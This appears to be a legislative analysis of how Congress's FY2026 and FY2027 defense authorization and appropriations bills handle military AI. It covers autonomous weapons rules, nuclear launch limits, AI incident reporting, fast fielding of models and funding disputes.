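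Section 1533 requires the Secretary to set up a cross-functional team for AI "model assessment and oversight", as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. Under a 2016 law, such teams have members from several offices and can exercise authority delegated by the Secretary. The team matters because a military service that buys a model has an interest in finding that it works. A shared assessment would let the department compare results across services, and would depend less on the CDAO's rank than a review run by that office alone would.

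A separate security provision calls for a framework to protect contractor-supplied AI from dangers such as tampered training data and model theft. Even if a model performs well in an assessment, someone could later alter the model or its data and invalidate the result.

The act also creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials, which must form policy on evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more capable than those now in use. These include artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The committee's subject is broader than weapons. The act does not stop the department from buying such a system before the committee finishes planning for it.

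The authorizers required the Defense Department to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2024 notice requirement applied to changes in the directive's text, so it did not cover waivers. Once notified of a waiver, members can ask about the particular weapon, and the appropriators could withhold money for it.

The authorizers also addressed AI in nuclear command and control for the second year in a row. In section 224, they provided for an institute for AI research on national security and defense, which originated in the House as section 219 of *H. R. 3838*.

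The two best-known AI proposals disputed in the final negotiations concerned commerce and state law, and neither would have changed how the Pentagon reviews weapons. Negotiators dropped a Senate provision that would have given American buyers priority for advanced AI chips over buyers in China and some other countries. The White House and House Republican leaders had also wanted to attach a ban on state AI laws, but negotiators left it out.

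### The final spending act

The appropriators needed longer to finish their bill. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* reports that the Senate committee approved a $852.5 billion defense bill on July 31, 2025, about $21 billion more than the House bill. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* lists the compromise at $839.2 billion. The House passed the compromise on January 22, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year (MacGregor and Modigliani, *FY26 Defense Approps Bill Within Sight*, 2026), and it became law soon afterwards.

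This time there was a joint explanatory statement, which gives the instructions in the House and Senate committee reports the same weight as its own unless it states otherwise. This gave the House's AI passages a standing that the previous year's report never had. By then the negotiators also had the NDAA. They cited it when they raised funding for the factory network to $177.4 million, and tied their briefings to a reporting date in it. Here the two sets of committees worked much as the textbook describes, except that the House appropriators had proposed the money first.

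Elsewhere the act supports AI and autonomy through small additions to research lines. These are some of them, from a defense-wide research account of $35.2 billion:

| Addition | Budget line | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Mass production of long-range drones | Defense Innovation Unit | $40 million |
| Autonomous flight controls for fixed-wing aircraft | Special operations technology | $12.5 million |
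| Energy-efficient AI training and use | Defense Innovation Unit | $10 million |
| Security for swarms of uncrewed systems | Rapid prototyping | $10 million |
| Autonomous interception of cruise missiles | DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency | $5 million |

The tables attach no conditions on human judgment to these items, but the directive still applies because it binds the department regardless of where the money comes from. An autonomous interceptor might be exempt from senior review if an operator supervised it and it defended an occupied base.

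The department also received $156.2 billion from a separate budget law of July 2025, passed through a procedure called reconciliation. The Armed Services Committees drafted the law's defense provisions, so the authorizers, not the appropriators, provided this money. The department had allocated $869.2 million of it to the DIU's main research line and requested no regular funding for that line, to which the appropriators added $140 million. Judging Congress's support for military technology by the spending act alone would therefore miss most of the line's funding.

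The appropriators went further on missile warning than the House had in June. According to the joint explanatory statement, Section 8149 of the act forbids the department to end the satellite program that the House had wanted it to reconsider. In 2023 the same worry had led the House committee to ask for an assessment and propose holding back part of a related program's budget. Congress had enacted the ban by early 2026, again without mentioning AI.

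The negotiators also rejected an Army request to move larger sums between programs without first notifying Congress. They supported faster purchasing in general but warned that "rapid delivery of ineffective weapon systems at exorbitant cost" would not help the troops. In that passage they judged weapons by cost and performance and did not mention human control. The negotiators finished their text about a month before the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models reached a crisis.

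## May to December 2026: competing rules for autonomous weapons and the bills that fund them

In February 2026 the Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic fell out because Anthropic would not permit its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Existing law did little to settle the dispute. Congress had asked for notices and reports on autonomous weapons, but the standard for human judgment was in a directive that the department could rewrite by itself.

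The dispute prompted several bills, mostly from Democrats. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced one on June 2. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin had their own bills, as did Senator Mark Kelly with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The bill that got furthest was introduced by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed on June 8. Two days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its NDAA for fiscal 2027, S. 4784, whose sections on autonomous weapons and AI largely track the Coons-Reed bill, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee also included substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits Kelly with the provision that keeps humans in authority over lethal force.

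Reed is the senior Democrat on Armed Services, and Coons is the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee. An appropriator therefore helped write the more detailed of the two sets of weapons rules and put them in the authorizers' bill. The Republican majority accepted the language into the base text, the committee's working draft. This is evidence against a simple split between authorizers and appropriators in the Senate, but much weaker evidence about the House, where Ken Calvert's subcommittee has different members and works under a rule against writing policy in spending bills.

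The Senate committee did less to address domestic surveillance, the other issue in the Anthropic dispute. The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills.

### Weapons: who writes the rules

The House authorizers took a different approach. In May, their subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation drafted section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The section gives the Secretary of Defense one year after enactment to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies.

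The main change is that the revised policy would have to cover AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The draft names operational planning, target development, engagement recommendations and weaponeering, which means matching a munition to a target. The policy would then cover software that produces target lists, which the directive apparently does not.

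The draft is much less definite about what the rules should be. It lists eight subjects that the policy must address and leaves the answers to the Secretary. A Secretary could keep the present senior reviews for most weapons, or could let a much lower official approve them, and either choice might count as "appropriate and operationally responsive". The Senate committee wrote more of the answers into its bill:

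| Matter | House subcommittee draft | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The Secretary sets requirements for each category of system | The directive's existing review process becomes law |
| Human control | "Realistic and combat-effective" requirements for intervention and override | Operators can supervise the system, intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe allows manual control |
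| Records | "Appropriate" requirements for auditability and traceability | The system keeps records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Testing | Tests that match the risk of the mission | Set criteria for verification, validation, testing and evaluation |

The two approaches could conflict over software updates. The Senate text would make the directive's review process law, presumably including the repeat reviews after substantial changes. The House draft would instead require the Secretary to write procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after material changes to software, models or data.

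If engineers retrain a drone's recognition software every week on new battlefield images, three senior officials could not sensibly review each version, so the House authorizers are responding to a real problem. But retraining can also introduce errors that a review of last month's version would not catch. A workable law probably has to say which changes are large enough to need a new approval, but Section 1513 leaves that decision to the department.

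The House deadline would run from when the NDAA becomes law, so the department could comply with section 1513 by submitting much the same update the White House had ordered in June, and could change it again at the next yearly review. The Senate's requirements would remain in force despite such changes.

The House draft has stronger reporting requirements. Twice a year through 2032, the Secretary would tell the congressional defense committees which systems and uses had gone through review, and whether the department had approved, restricted or suspended them. The reports would also describe any significant effects on purchasing and resources. House defense appropriators would receive the reports along with the authorizers, and could compare a weapon's review record with its budget line. The draft does not require the department to suspend any program while it writes the new policy.

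### Too weak or too strict

Neither text is meant to stop autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee kept the old phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spelled out more of what that judgment should involve. Supervision is also a looser duty than approval. An operator who watches twenty drones and can call off any of them is supervising, even if each drone picks its own target.

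People who wanted firmer limits kept pressing for them into the autumn. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for "robust guardrails" in the final NDAA to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. The House draft is easier to criticize by that standard, since a Secretary who wanted weak rules could write them and still comply.

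The risk of jamming is a serious argument against requiring that an operator always be able to monitor and stop a drone. Militaries want autonomy partly because an enemy can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, leaving the operator with no monitoring data and no way to send an order to stop. A law that demanded both at every moment would rule out autonomous weapons in the conditions that make them attractive. Accepting a fail-safe that makes the drone break off on its own would reduce the conflict, but the enemy could then defeat the drone by jamming it. The House phrase "realistic and combat-effective" leaves room for the department to choose between these two approaches. The Senate's list of requirements leaves less room, although much would depend on how the department's lawyers read "supervision".

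Both versions rely on testing, where the appropriators matter more than either text. The Senate committee would make the department's chief operational tester responsible for ensuring that weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The department's fiscal 2027 request would cut that office's budget by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The appropriators decide whether the office has the money to do the work the authorizers assign. In 2025 the House appropriators defended the office against an earlier round of cuts. If they restored its funding in the fiscal 2027 bill, they would help enforce the Senate's weapons rules even if the bill didn't mention autonomy.

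### Nuclear launch and nuclear targeting

The Republican-led Senate committee's bill would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This goes further than anything Congress has enacted on the subject. A launch ban failed in 2023, and the fiscal 2025 act contained only a policy statement.

The Senate's ban left out targeting. Gillibrand's bill would also ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, as the Arms Control Association points out. Under the Senate's ban, planners could still use software to rank enemy sites, assign a warhead to each one and prepare the options that an officer shows to the President. The ban would not apply because the President alone would decide to launch, even though software had shaped the options. Gillibrand's bill is aimed at that earlier stage. Neither ban would clearly cover false warnings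 of an attack, a gap that the 2023 bill also had.

Section 1513 of the House draft has no clause on nuclear weapons. But its category of "target development" is not limited to conventional weapons, so the policy it requires could also cover nuclear targeting software, under whatever rules the Secretary chose. The missing clause is poor evidence that House authorizers opposed a launch ban, because the subcommittee that wrote the section deals with cyber and technology, while the Strategic Forces subcommittee handles nuclear forces.

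Nuclear command does appear elsewhere in the Senate bill. The table of contents in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists a section that changes a regular report on nuclear plans, including the command and control system. Another section limits funds until the department reports on its strategy for buying an Airborne Command Post capability, aircraft from which commanders can direct forces if an attack destroys the command centers on the ground. House appropriators used the same method of limiting funds for missile-warning satellites in 2023.

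### New work for the AI office

The department moved the CDAO down a level in 2025, and the House subcommittee draft would leave it there. Section 1512 of the draft would have the CDAO set up a framework for putting new AI models on the department's shared platforms, aiming to have them ready within 30 days of public release.

To meet that goal, the office would create standard steps for bringing in vendors and would test models for security, including by deliberately attacking them. It would work with the Chief Information Officer to speed up authorization, partly by reusing paperwork from earlier approvals. A registry would track each model's versions, performance and security status. The framework would have to comply with existing rules on testing. The 30 days is an objective, so the CDAO could take 60 without breaking the law. But the office would have to measure how long each stage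 takes and report to the congressional defense committees every year through fiscal 2030, which would give it a reason to move quickly.

Section 1512 covers platforms that serve many parts of the department, not software built for a single weapon or mission. The same subcommittee prepared report language on using "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks in many steps, for joint military planning. A model could enter the department through the CDAO's fast route and then help plan an operation, when section 1513 would apply. The subcommittee evidently wanted both speed and a broader policy, and left the department to reconcile them.

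A third section, 1501, would create a permanent program for reporting AI failures. The House Armed Services Committee draft defines an incident broadly enough to include near misses. If an AI system labeled a school bus as a military truck and an analyst caught the error in time, that could still count, because the error might have caused serious harm under foreseeable circumstances. For incidents grave enough to need a department-wide response, the department would have to write a plan to correct the fault and confirm that the fixes were in place before operational use continued. Service members and contractors could report in good faith without facing retaliation for the report alone.

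The Senate committee proposed something similar, a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The two Armed Services committees were close on this issue, so a compromise should be easy. One gap in the House version is that it lets the Secretary choose which official receives the reports. That official could be the CDAO, who would then be responsible both for deploying models quickly and for collecting evidence that they had been deployed too soon.

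The two chambers treated the CDAO's superior, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, differently. Section 211 of the House draft would have the under secretary review the military services' research budgets each year and certify whether they were adequate. S. 4784 has two sections limiting the under secretary's travel money and three more limiting travel money for the Secretary's office or the Secretary of the Air Force. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, and the travel limits seem to reflect that general quarrel more than any dispute over AI.

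The Senate bill would also create a United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. According to the Arms Control Association, its duties would include joint training, doctrine and interoperability. The services and the CDAO would have to deal with a new authority over uncrewed weapons, and appropriators would have to pay for its headquarters and staff.

### Money for software, and savings from it

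The House provision most likely to bother appropriators concerns accounting. Congress gives the department separate money for research, procurement and operations, and the appropriators control a program partly by deciding how much goes into each account. AI software fits these accounts badly because engineers keep developing a model after military units start using it.

Section 1511 of the draft would direct the department to allow any of the three kinds of money to be used for any stage of a software product's life. An office could retrain a model with its operating funds instead of waiting for a research budget. The department's regulations could not add restrictions beyond those in law. This would loosen a control that appropriators use every year. They could tighten it again in the spending act, because the section applies only so far as other law allows. This potential conflict, over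 who controls the money, is sharper than the one in the weapons provisions.

Democrats say that a $1 billion cut in H.R. 9495, the House defense appropriators' bill for fiscal 2027, rests on savings that the majority assumes AI will bring. The subcommittee's 2023 cut to civilian staff is a precedent for this charge. But appropriators also assume savings from unfilled posts and slow spending, so whether the Democrats are right depends on the reason given in the bill or its report, H. Rept. 119-715. If they are right, the new cut would have the same timing problem as the 2023 one.

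Such a cut could also conflict with the Senate authorizers' bill. Section 1107 of S. 4784 would forbid spending on certain hiring freezes, reductions in force and hiring delays. If the House appropriators took the $1 billion from civilian payrolls, managers might have to save it without some of the usual methods. That would be a disagreement over AI and the workforce, and it would not show the subcommittee's view of autonomous weapons or nuclear launch.

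### The Senate appropriators in November

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its defense bill last, on November 16, more than six weeks into the fiscal year. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion, almost exactly the amount requested. The committee names drone and counter-drone technology among the areas that need more money, and complains of slow progress in buying innovative technologies.

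The committee's main complaint was that the administration had, for the second year in a row, requested one-time money through reconciliation for many core programs. It said that a continuing resolution does not extend such money, and that the department had committed only half of the 2025 sum almost a year after Congress provided it. The bill moves nearly $69 billion back into regular funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*.

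This argument matters for AI because the Defense Innovation Unit's main research line had depended on the 2025 reconciliation law. A program with one-time money can start fast and then run out of funds, while appropriators review regular funding each year. The Armed Services committees drafted the defense part of that law, so the appropriators were also defending their own role. But they directed their criticism at the administration, and it was about missiles far more than software.

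On at least one large item, Senate appropriators followed their own chamber's authorizers. Their bill funds a 3.6 percent military pay raise, for which the Republican summary cites S. 4784. House authorizers wanted raises of 5 to 7 percent depending on rank, according to Federal Budget IQ. This split is between the House and the Senate rather than between authorizers and appropriators. The split over weapons rules is similar, with Coons and Reed backing one text and House authorizers another.

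### Delayed by the Iran war

The votes on the NDAA are a poor guide to what members thought of its AI sections. Mike Rogers, the House Armed Services chair, and Adam Smith, its senior Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 8800, together on May 13, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *To authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027 for military activities* (2026). The committee approved it 44 to 12 on June 4 after a 14-hour markup, MeriTalk reported. The committee Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary* praised the result as a continuation of the committee's "strong bipartisan work".

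By July that agreement had broken down. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version of the NDAA on July 14 over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). Eight days later the House passed its own version by 216 to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, quotes Smith's explanation that supporting anything in defense meant supporting the war "de facto". House Republicans had also arranged to attach a voter identification bill before sending the NDAA to the Senate. A Democrat who opposed the war would have voted no even if they supported section 1501.

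In early December the government was running on temporary funding that expired on December 11. On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward a single package that would combine another stopgap with the NDAA and other bills, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Thune said the NDAA had "come together" and needed to be attached to another bill. He said the text of a deal could appear that weekend, but negotiators were still talking. They had not yet revealed whether the final NDAA would contain the Senate's weapons requirements, the House's instruction to the Secretary, or some mixture.

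The two parties had not agreed on a full-year defense budget, though Senate Republicans were increasingly open to a Democratic proposal that could deny money for offensive operations against Iran and pay to replace munitions. If Congress passes only a stopgap, new AI duties from the authorizing committees could become law without a new defense spending act to fund them, as happened in fiscal 2025.

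Democrats won the House in November and will take control on January 3, when bills that have not become law lapse. Any AI provision left out of the December package would then have to be reintroduced in a House where Democrats choose the chairs of both committees.
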